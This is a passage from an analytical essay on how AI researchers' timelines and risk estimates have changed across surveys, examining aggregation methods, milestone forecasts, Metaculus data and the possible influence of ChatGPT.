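The method used to turn the answers into a date could matter more. For HLMI, switching from averaged probabilities to the median parameters of the fitted curves moves the 2016 date by only three years, but for milestones the choice can reverse a conclusion. Using median parameters, Zhang and colleagues reported that 13 of 18 milestones had moved earlier between 2016 and 2019. Their supplementary tables show that under the original method, which averages probabilities, only seven moved earlier and 11 moved later. Much of the apparent optimism about near-term milestones in 2019 therefore came from the calculation.

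Adamczewski examined these choices for the 2023 wave, looking first at the curves. The survey team fits its gamma curves by minimizing squared errors, which gives the same weight to a gap of five percentage points near 50% as near 99%, although the gap near 99% is a much larger difference in belief. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this way.

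Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, the log loss, which penalizes such misses more heavily:

*L* = −Σ [ *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*) ],

where *p* is the probability that the respondent stated and *q* is the one on the fitted curve. He also tried other families of curves, including some of his own design that pass through all three points exactly. None of this made more than a small difference to the aggregate, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

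The method of combining the curves matters more. Suppose that three researchers expect a 50% chance of HLMI in 10, 40 and 150 years, and that each has a gamma curve with shape 1. The chance that HLMI has arrived after *t* years is then

1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the person's own 50% wait. After 34 years, the three probabilities are 91%, 45% and 15%, and their average is 50%. The median approach takes the middle probability at each year, which always belongs to the second researcher, so it reaches 50% after 40 years.

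| Chance of HLMI | Average of the three curves | Median of the three curves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 34 years | 40 years |
| 80% | 143 years | 93 years |

Adamczewski found the same pattern in the survey data. The median gives later dates than the average for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, because the average gives more weight to extreme answers.

The two methods can also disagree about how much answers have changed between surveys. If the third researcher's wait falls from 150 years to 60 in the next survey and the others repeat their answers, the average reaches 50% after 27 years, seven years sooner than before, while the median stays at 40. If only the second researcher's wait changes, from 40 years to 25, the average falls by the same seven years, but the median falls by 15. A seven-year drop in the average could therefore come from a change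 in the typical researcher's view or in a single skeptic's.

Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Some forecasting researchers recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. That method fails here because many people's curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such value can determine the result.

His largest change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers, giving each equal weight. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported either date. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He argues that publishing two results lets readers choose the one that suits them, and most have chosen the earlier one, HLMI.

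| Calculation for 2023 | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Published method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, both pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published FAOL date is 2116. Adamczewski's rerun gave 2110, presumably because of small differences in the code or the data.)

When Adamczewski kept the two questions separate, his method gave nearly the same 50% dates as the published method, so pooling them explains almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073. Pooling has problems too, because the equal weights are a choice and it produces a date that neither group gave.

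### Whether the drop since 2022 survives

Adamczewski reanalyzed only the 2023 answers, so his work does not test the drop directly. The evidence still suggests that the drop would remain under any of his changes. The survey team fitted the same type of curve and averaged in the same way for both waves, and the HLMI and FAOL dates both moved earlier at both the 10% and 50% levels. Averaging the two questions in each wave would therefore also give an earlier date for the 2023 wave, although the drop would no longer be 13 years.

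Yuen's test gives stronger evidence because it requires no curve fitting. It discards the extreme answers, so the 12.5-year fall it measured in the wait for HLMI must have happened among people in the middle of the range, and a median would very probably show it too. Answers from the fixed-years group can't be compared this directly, because the group's horizons end in different calendar years in each wave.

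Adamczewski writes that AI Impacts plans to use his code for future waves, which could make later comparisons confusing. If a new wave's headline date comes from pooled questions or medians, it is comparable with a 2023 date calculated the same way, such as 2073, but not with 2047.

### One milestone through four surveys

Respondents in all four surveys forecast when AI could write a *New York Times* bestseller, and their answers show how changes in survey method can mix with changes in researchers' views. The forecast appears to have moved much earlier after 2016. Zhang and colleagues report that the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing this moved 24.7 years earlier, from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey.

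Ten of those years come from the method of calculation. The original averaging gives 2049 for the 2016 answers and 2035 for the 2019 answers (rounded), a drop of 14.7 years. Using median parameters instead barely changes the 2019 date but makes the 2016 date nine years later.

The question also changed. In the ESPAI version, AI only has to be capable of producing fiction of bestseller quality, and a short story counts as well as a novel. The 2019 version required a novel that actually reaches the list, and, as with the other 2019 milestones, someone had to do this publicly. The 2019 milestone is harder to meet, so the wording probably hid part of any change in researchers' views between 2016 and 2019.

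The raw answers also moved earlier. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 30 years to 15, although the mean doubled from 37 years to 73 because one of the 17 people in 2019 answered 1,000 years. In the fixed-years group, the average chance of success within ten years, the only horizon both questionnaires used, rose from 19% to 31%. But only 27 people forecast this milestone in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two years' answers.

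After 2019, the surveys returned to the 2016 wording and averaging method. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents gave this milestone at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2033. That is at least a year or two earlier than the 2019 date calculated with the same averaging. The easier 2016 wording could account for a shift of that size, so comparing the 2019 and 2023 answers gives little evidence about whether researchers' views changed.

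Only the comparison between 2022 and 2023 uses the same question and the same calculation for both years. In the fixed-probabilities group, the wait fell by 6.1 years (confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7, p = 0.004), or a little under five years after subtracting the time between the surveys. With 32 milestones tested, there is about an 11% chance that at least one would give a p-value this low by luck. But most of the other milestones also moved earlier, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

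## Surveys that asked other people other questions

The ESPAI team can measure changes in opinion because it asks nearly the same questions every time. Several other teams have surveyed AI researchers since 2022, but with their own samples and questions, so the results of different surveys don't form a trend. In 2022, 36% of researchers in one field thought an AI catastrophe plausible. In 2023, the median ESPAI respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2024, 3% of another sample said extinction was what worried them most. The 5% is a probability, while the other two figures are shares of people.

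### Who answered

In a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. *Survey: 36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe*, published by Improve the News, replaced "plausible" with "fear". Someone can call an event with a 1% probability plausible without fearing it much. In the same year, about three-quarters of ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 0% chance. The word "plausible", the limit to this century and the difference in field could each explain the gap between the two surveys.

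*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a larger survey from University College London (UCL). The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed a random sample of 99,516, offered no payment and analyzed 4,260 responses. The sample is broader than ESPAI's, which is drawn from people who published in leading AI venues, because the archive also includes papers by engineers who apply AI and social scientists who study it. A quarter of the respondents said their job did not mostly involve AI.

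The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4% in its FAQ, counting only the responses the UCL team analyzed. The fairest comparison is probably the share of invited people who reached the end, which was about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for the 2023 ESPAI wave. Katja Grace also criticizes the UCL team for not reporting any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves assume that people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers.

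The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a smaller survey in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). This result is compatible with ESPAI's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, because the AAAI question was about a method and ESPAI's was about a date. Someone could give both answers if they expected researchers to invent better methods by the 2040s.

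Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and about 110 replied. Most of the people he emailed had written NeurIPS papers, but he also contacted about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections and participants in an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Of those who replied, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, not counting any bias from who chose to reply. Including the safety fellows probably made little difference. If they and the LinkedIn contacts had supplied 20 of the replies and all 20 had agreed, agreement among the rest would still have been about 73%.

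Only 21% of Field's respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. This idea is part of an argument by Stuart Russell. In 2023, 54% of ESPAI respondents rated the problem Russell describes as at least very important, but they had just read a summary of his argument. Field's respondents were asked whether they already knew one of its technical terms, so the two results don't conflict. Neither result shows whether awareness has grown.

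Some samples consist of people chosen for their expertise or prominence. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 AI risk experts from industry, academia, government and the community, whose answers identified AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. People who specialize in AI risk may well see more of it than the average conference author. The same caution applies to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. It reports that many of them expect AI to have more impact than all previous technological revolutions, because AI could automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Field's earlier survey was mostly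 of ordinary authors, so a difference between the two projects' results would be weak evidence that opinion had changed.

### What people volunteer and what they say when asked

The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories by hand, giving some answers two or three labels. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people.

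O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term risks. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, is a little more cautious. She writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI or aligning it with human values. That category has 4.0% of the answers. Three related categories are advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3% category, these cover between 4% and 12% of respondents, depending on how much they overlap.

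Even 12% would not be the share of researchers who take extinction seriously, because people could name only one main worry and may have had others. In the UCL survey, 8.8% named misinformation, but when the ESPAI team asked about it directly in 2023, 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For economic inequality, the figures were 3.8% and 71%.

The same thing happened within the UCL survey. When respondents picked possible harms from a list, cybercrime was among the three most popular choices. In the open question, only 0.9% of answers concerned fraud and 1.2% security, though some respondents whose answers were labeled "malicious use" may have had crime in mind.

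So 3% of researchers can name extinction as their main worry while the median researcher gives it a 5% chance. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is certain that criminals already use AI might well name criminal use instead. The open question measures which harm comes to mind first, while the probability question measures how likely one harm seems. A researcher can also worry little about extinction because it seems far off, which would affect the answer to the open question more than the probability estimate.

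UCL could still measure change by asking the open question again in the same way. With samples of this size, a rise from 3.4% to about 4.3% would be larger than chance usually produces. UCL has asked the question only once, so the figure can't show whether worry about extinction has grown or faded since ESPAI began.

### Whether researchers now prefer a slower pace

Three surveys have asked about the speed of AI development, and their results appear to show a steady movement toward caution. In 2023, 35% of respondents wanted slower progress. In 2024, about 40% opposed rapid development, and in 2026 more than half favored a slowdown or a halt.

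| Survey | Question | Wanted less speed | Wanted more speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | Which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make you most optimistic for humanity? | 35% | 38% |
| UCL, June and July 2024 | Do you agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible"? | About 40% disagreed | 29% agreed |
| Survey reported in November 2026 | Views on slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half | Not comparable |

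The UCL percentages come from Tech Brew (2025). In the 2023 ESPAI wave, 27% preferred the current pace and 35% a slower one. Since neither group wanted to go faster, about 62% might have been expected to disagree with the UCL statement that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible", but only about 40% did. This comparison suggests that support for speed grew between 2023 and 2024, while comparing only the 35% who wanted a slower pace with the 40% suggests that it shrank. Neither comparison is reliable, because the UCL respondents came from a broader population and could also choose a neutral answer.

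The survey Sandle reported in November 2026 was about "frontier" development, meaning work on the most advanced AI systems, which only a few companies do. A university researcher might want those companies to slow down and still hope for faster progress in medical imaging or robotics. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents were also told to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry that a careful lab would lose ground to a careless one.

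The answer options also affect the results. Most of the 35% in 2023 chose "somewhat slower", and only about 5% chose "much slower". The survey didn't offer "stop" as an option. Adding it can draw in people who oppose developing some kind of AI at all, and counting "slow" and "stop" together produces a larger total than either alone.

Who answered could matter as much. Suppose that 35% of the field favors slowing down, exactly as in 2023, but that these people are more likely than their colleagues to respond to a survey about the dangers of AI. To turn 35% into 50%, their relative likelihood of responding would have to be

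(0.5/0.5) ÷ (0.35/0.65) ≈ 1.9

times as high. That is a large difference, but not an implausible one if the invitation mentions catastrophic risk or the sponsor is known for warning about it.

The margin of error on the 2023 figure is only about four points, so the shift would be far too large for chance if the two surveys had sampled the same population and asked the same question. Researchers may have become more cautious in the three years between the surveys, but these two results don't show that they did. ESPAI's 2024 wave would be a better comparison for the 35%, if it kept the pace question.

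People can also favor speed and still be concerned about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found in the UCL survey that people who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Of this group, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. Growing belief that AGI is inevitable could therefore raise both support for speed and worry about extinction.

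### Old answers in new papers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would match a typical human in most professions. This was an easier standard, which the ESPAI team later tightened. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would meet it by some time between 2040 and 2050, and about a one-in-three chance that the outcome would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The paper appeared in an online archive in August 2025, and some readers have mistaken its results for new data.

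If the survey is misread as one from 2025, it seems to continue the ESPAI series. Its forecast of a date between 2040 and 2050 is close to ESPAI's 2047, which would suggest that forecasts had settled after the sharp drop of 2023. Its one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome is higher than the combined mean of 27% in the 2023 ESPAI wave, which would suggest that worry had since risen. The survey supports neither conclusion, because it was done before the first ESPAI wave. The people who answered it were also forecasting a wait of about 27 to 38 years, rather than the 15 to 25 years that the same dates would have meant in 2025.

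The sample was also unusual. Of the 170 people who replied to Müller and Bostrom, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and people who attend these are presumably more interested in the subject than most AI researchers. Even with the correct date, the survey is a weak starting point for a trend that continues with ESPAI.

Shorter delays can also mislead, because forecasts can change as quickly as they did between 2022 and 2023. The UCL team collected its answers in June and July 2024 but published the main paper in March 2026, so its 3% figure describes opinion less than a year after the 2023 ESPAI wave. The journal version of the 2023 ESPAI results came out in 2025. Sorting these papers by publication year would make it look as if the UCL respondents answered well after events they had not yet seen.

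### Whether to ask researchers for probabilities at all

The UCL team chose an open question partly because it objects to the kind ESPAI asks. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about how uncertain or divided researchers are and leaves no room to describe risk in other terms. They also point out that the organization behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

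Their argument draws on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", the idea that people who build a technology see its flaws and are unsure about it, while people one step removed, who rely on it or promote it, are more confident. Requiring the builders to give a number in a survey could therefore hide the doubt that makes their views informative. The UCL team says its results support this idea, but its main comparison is between researchers and the public. A direct test would ask both researchers and people one step away, such as investors or company executives, how sure they were.

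Part of the objection is more about how people use the results than how ESPAI collects them. A single median hides disagreement, but the individual answers show plenty of it. Other methods can show a different kind of disagreement. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Luye Bao and colleagues grouped people by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 21% were simply positive. A median probability of catastrophe would not distinguish a person in the largest group from someone who expects little good or harm.

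Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to take the 2023 ESPAI survey after reading its questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required him to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The UCL results lend some support to his second objection, since only 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the team didn't define AGI.

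The assumption affects what the answers mean. If a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad effect if it does, the overall chance of such an effect is

0.5 × 5% = 2.5%.

Quoting the 5% as this person's estimate of the risk from HLMI would double their actual estimate. The correction is probably small for most ESPAI respondents, because very few answered "never" when asked for a date. The direct questions about extinction, which do not depend on HLMI, also had medians of 5% or more in 2023. Dietterich's objection therefore weakens the evidence from one question but doesn't explain away the overall result.

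Grace gives two reasons for asking. The first is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and even rough guesses can show that this is false. The second is that a government deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it into use has to guess how large the harms and benefits will be, and many informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess. The first reason requires only that the answers reflect real concern, but the second requires them to be better than the alternatives, and AI Impacts offers no test of that.

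Another worry is that people who say "5%" may mean something tiny. Grace replies that someone whose true estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1. She adds that if 5% meant less than 1%, it would be hard to say what the many answers of 10% or 50% meant. But in the wording experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, people gave far lower estimates after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace knows of only one such result, and she notes that the lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. That is fair, but the higher answers are not necessarily more accurate either.

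AI Impacts describes the forecasts as rough estimates and says they are a reason to analyze the issues further more than to act on the exact figures. Repeating a rough question with similar people can still reveal change. However well the UCL question captures what researchers have on their minds, it would also have to be repeated to reveal change.

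## Whether GPT-3 and ChatGPT moved the forecasts

Changes in the sample and the wording probably explain only part of the thirteen-year drop in the HLMI date, which means many researchers must have changed their minds between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The usual explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, came out in 2020, between the 2019 and 2022 surveys.

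### Before and after each release

Zhang and colleagues finished collecting answers by mid-March 2020, about two months before OpenAI described GPT-3. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing only a few examples of each task. The researchers surveyed in 2022 had probably heard of it, because OpenAI presented the paper at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences from which both surveys drew their samples. Yet the 50% date was 2060 in both the 2019 and 2022 surveys.

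GPT-3 may have moved the forecasts even though the 2019 and 2022 surveys produced the same date. The 2019 survey asked about an easier target, so researchers who gave the same date for the harder one in 2022 may have expected faster progress. The samples were also small enough to hide a shift of several years.

The forecast date did move between the 2022 and 2023 waves, but ChatGPT is only one possible cause because so much else happened in those fourteen months. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The Center for AI Safety later published a statement on extinction risk, US senators held hearings on AI, and governments began drafting rules. Grace and colleagues mention ChatGPT, the two public statements and the government activity as background to the 2023 wave. They also cite President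 Biden's executive order on AI, but he signed it on October 30, six days after the survey closed, so it can't have influenced the answers.

With one survey before these events and one after, we can't tell which events mattered, or whether the date was already falling when ChatGPT came out. There is also no unaffected group to compare against. Every AI researcher lived through the same year, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, found that all five types of experts it looked at had shortened their estimates in recent years.

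### Did language tasks move more than physical ones?

The milestone questions can partly substitute for a comparison group. If language models caused the change, forecasts for tasks that consist of reading, writing or speaking should have moved more than forecasts for tasks that need a robot. The table shows by how many years the median-probability wait fell between 2022 and 2023 for people who got the fixed-probabilities framing. A negative number means the wait grew.

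| Forecast | Fall in the wait for a 50% chance | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Transcribe speech in noisy places | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Translate speech, learning from subtitled films | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 |
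| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |
| Replace truck drivers | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Replace AI researchers | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |

Most of the rows fit the prediction. AI Impacts reports that the forecast for the bestseller, combining both framings, moved to about 2030, cutting the wait by more than half. But the intervals are wide, and the data are compatible with a fall of almost five years for laundry and only two and a half for the bestseller.

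Grouping all 32 repeated tasks gives a more reliable comparison.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average fall in the wait, in years | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or speech | 12 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Music | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Games | 7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mathematics, code and physics | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An analyst can then estimate the effect of language models as a difference between differences:

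(average fall for text and speech tasks) − (average fall for all other tasks).

Forecast waits fell by 2.6 years for the 12 text and speech tasks and by 1.0 year for the other 20, a difference of 1.6 years with a standard error of roughly half a year. Taking the difference removes anything that shortened every wait equally, such as the time that passed between the survey waves or a sample that was more optimistic about AI in general. The 1.0-year fall is slightly less than the time between the waves, so the forecast dates for the other tasks did not move earlier on average.

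That is fairly good evidence that something specific to language changed researchers' forecasts, but it has two weaknesses. Anyone sorting the tasks into groups today already knows the results, and a different sorting would change the numbers a little. The standard error also treats the tasks as independent, although each respondent forecast four of them. The narrower comparison between language and robot tasks is inconclusive because there are only three robot tasks, and the difference of 1.4 years has a standard error of about one year.

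### Exceptions and false alarms

The expected wait for the robot race fell by 3.5 years, more than for most language tasks, but ChatGPT is an unlikely reason to expect faster robots. Essays are one of the things ChatGPT does best, yet the wait for the high-school essay could not fall far because respondents already placed it among the nearest milestones.

Some of the shifts are probably due to chance. Grace and colleagues ran 39 tests, counting the occupations, HLMI and FAOL, and 13 had p-values below 0.05. If nothing had changed, about two would have fallen below 0.05 by chance. The paper does not report a correction for the number of tests. Only the HLMI drop passes the strictest common one, the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests to give a threshold of 0.0013.

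The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results below 5%. An analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank *k* at which

*p* ≤ (*k*/39) × 0.05,

then accepts that result and every one ranked above it. The sixth-smallest p-value is 0.0072, just under its limit of 0.0077, and no later one passes. The six accepted results are HLMI, FAOL, AI researchers, retail salespeople, the bestseller and the translation of speech. Neither the robot race nor any other physical task is among them.

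The expected wait for machines to replace AI researchers fell so much partly because it was long to begin with. Surgeons are a better comparison than truck drivers because respondents in 2023 expected machines to replace both surgeons and AI researchers only after HLMI. The wait for surgeons fell by 5.9 years, about a quarter as much. AI researchers mostly read, write and code, while surgeons work with their hands, so the difference also suggests that language models contributed, although the two intervals overlap slightly.

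The task forecasts moved too little to explain the drop in the HLMI date by themselves. Respondents must have concluded that progress on language would carry over to everything else, or changed their HLMI forecasts for reasons unrelated to these tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation in 2019 between a person's milestone forecasts and their forecast for human-level AI. If that was still true in 2023, a researcher could have expected a machine-written bestseller much sooner without expecting HLMI any sooner.

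### When forecasters on Metaculus changed their minds

Surveys a year or more apart can't show when opinion moved. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and can revise their answers at any time, has a more continuous record.

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The first, by the user Anthony (2020), is about a "weakly general" system and opened on January 18, 2020. The second, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), has stricter criteria. It opened on August 23, 2020, after GPT-3, so it has no forecasts from before that model to compare with later ones.

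The forecasts on both questions show no sign that GPT-3 caused a lasting shift toward earlier dates. The forecast for the weakly general system moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021. The forecast for the harder question also drifted later during 2021.

The table gives the forecast date for the harder question at several points. Two of the dates come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, and another comes from Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023).

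| When | Forecast date for general AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 ("50 years away") | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* |
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| January 2023 | 2039 | Grace and colleagues, citing a review from that month |
| March 24, 2023 | About 2033 | Chris_Leong |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | Grace and colleagues |
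| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |

Between spring 2022 and January 2023, the forecast date moved about 18 years earlier. ChatGPT came out in that period, but so did several other important systems. Between January and spring 2023, the date moved another six to eight years earlier, and GPT-4 is the most obvious cause. The call for a pause appeared on March 22, 2023, too late to explain most of that change. The later statement on extinction risk, the hearings and the new rules had no lasting effect, since the date was still 2031 in early 2025.

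The fall seems to have begun well before ChatGPT. In the comments on Chris_Leong's post, the pseudonymous writer gwern described the series as an inverted V that rose throughout 2021 and dropped steeply from about December. The timing puzzled him because the impressive systems he could think of, such as Google's language model PaLM, came out in February 2022 or later. Another commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month and suggested that forecasters may have reacted to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step.

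Forecasters disagreed about whether the fall was steady. Gabe M, another commenter, drew a straight line through the whole series and found that the date was moving 5.5 years earlier per year. On that trend, the forecast would have reached the current date in October 2025, but late that month it was still more than seven years away. dsj thought the data better fit a single sharp revision in early 2022, with little movement before or after. But the table shows larger falls during the rest of 2022 and early 2023, so several separate revisions seem most likely.

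The 2022 ESPAI wave surveyed conference authors from June to August, after PaLM and after the Metaculus date had started to fall, but its HLMI date was about the same as in 2016. The evidence that persuaded forecasters in the first half of 2022 apparently did not persuade most researchers, even though it came from their own field. This makes ChatGPT or GPT-4 a more plausible cause of the later drop among researchers, since research papers alone had not been enough.

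Metaculus is also imperfect evidence. People who forecast AI in their spare time probably follow it more closely than most researchers, and the site's definition of general AI is less demanding than HLMI. The mix of forecasters also changes. In one month of spring 2022, the number of people forecasting the weakly general system rose from 284 to 354, so newcomers may have caused some of that month's drop in the forecast.

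The site's forecasts don't always agree with one another either. In March 2023, forecasters expected general AI about eight years after a weakly general system, but on a separate question they expected superintelligence only 42.6 months after the weakly general one. The commenter Christopher King pointed out that these dates cannot all be right, since a superintelligent system should not arrive before general AI.

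### New evidence or publicity

News coverage of AI grew enormously after ChatGPT's release, and researchers may have changed their forecasts because of the excitement rather than anything they learned about the technology. These explanations are hard to separate because ChatGPT both attracted the attention and gave researchers new evidence of what AI could do.

The task forecasts are evidence against general excitement about AI as the cause. Such excitement should also have moved the forecast dates for laundry and truck driving earlier, and it did not. But most of the coverage was about chatbots, so the same pattern could appear if researchers had read many articles about them.

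The answers about risk are also hard to explain by publicity alone. The two open letters got wide coverage in 2023, yet the mean chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The Metaculus date also did not drift back as the excitement over ChatGPT faded, at least until 2025.

ChatGPT may also have shown many researchers what language models could already do. A specialist in computer vision might never have tried GPT-3 but could test ChatGPT in a minute. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that the 2022 respondents put several milestones about five years away, although ChatGPT reached them a few months later. The commenter thought AI had clearly reached at least one of them before the survey. If so, part of the 2023 revision came from researchers learning about capabilities that already existed when they answered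 in 2022.

### What people say changed their minds

The published ESPAI results don't show why respondents revised their forecasts. The closest survey question asked how much slower AI progress over the past decade would have been with half as much of various inputs. In 2023, respondents thought halving the drop in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, ahead of halving research effort, data, funding or progress in algorithms. Grace and colleagues suspect some people misunderstood the question, because a surprising number answered 0% or 100%. The question was also about what drove progress, which may not be what changed respondents' forecasts.

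A few forecasters have explained why they revised their forecasts. One moved the date for the weakly general system from 2034 to 2026 after DeepMind published Gato, a single model that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. The forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to combine such abilities in one system, and Gato removed that doubt. An anonymous commenter on Chris_Leong's post credited direct access to the models. Before people could use them, the commenter wrote, news about AI had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and only direct access showed that GPT-4 worked. Accounts from two volunteers on forecasting sites are weak evidence about thousands of conference authors, but they show how a technical result and a public release can each change a forecast.

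In 2025, researchers also cited technical progress, mostly to explain what they expected next. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of 25 interviewees described a path from AI that helps people write code to AI that does research on its own. Four mentioned the length of the tasks AI systems can complete as a way to track progress. Interviewees at the leading AI companies were less skeptical of explosive growth than those in universities. People at the companies may see stronger evidence first, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to work there.

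80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts lengthened their AGI timelines during 2025, then shortened them again within months. The evidence it lists for the reversal includes models that finish software tasks that would take a professional a full day, new results in mathematics, and Anthropic's report that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. That evidence does not include any single product release like ChatGPT.

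The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could help separate the effect of evidence from that of publicity, because its members explain their forecasts in writing. The institute found that between 2025 and 2026, expectations of AI's impact rose less among the public than among experts or superforecasters, although the public presumably learns about AI mostly from the news. Publicity alone probably wouldn't produce that pattern. AI Impacts could help answer the question for conference authors by asking in its next survey when each person last changed their forecast and what prompted the change.

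## Whether experts revised their forecasts far enough

In the 2023 survey, researchers predicted that HLMI would arrive thirteen years earlier than they had predicted in 2022. They revised late if the evidence for faster progress already existed in 2022, and they may also have revised too little if AI has since advanced faster than they expected in 2023. Nobody can check the HLMI forecast yet, but respondents also predicted dates for dozens of narrower milestones, and enough of those have reached their predicted dates or been achieved early to allow a partial test.

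### The standard for a good revision

A sound forecast already includes every revision that the forecaster can foresee. A researcher who gives HLMI a 35% chance by 2047, but expects to say 50% next year, has a reason to say 50% today. Sound forecasters do change their minds, but they can't predict which way they will move on average. As a formula,

*p*(now) = E[*p*(later)],

where E is the average over everything that might happen in the meantime, weighted by its probability.

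Suppose this researcher sees a one-in-four chance that a startlingly capable system will appear within a year. If it appears, the researcher will raise the estimate to 56%. If it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 28%. The average of the two is

0.25 × 56% + 0.75 × 28% = 35%,

the same as today's estimate. In most years this person becomes a little more doubtful, and occasionally the estimate jumps. A long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise can therefore be perfectly sound.

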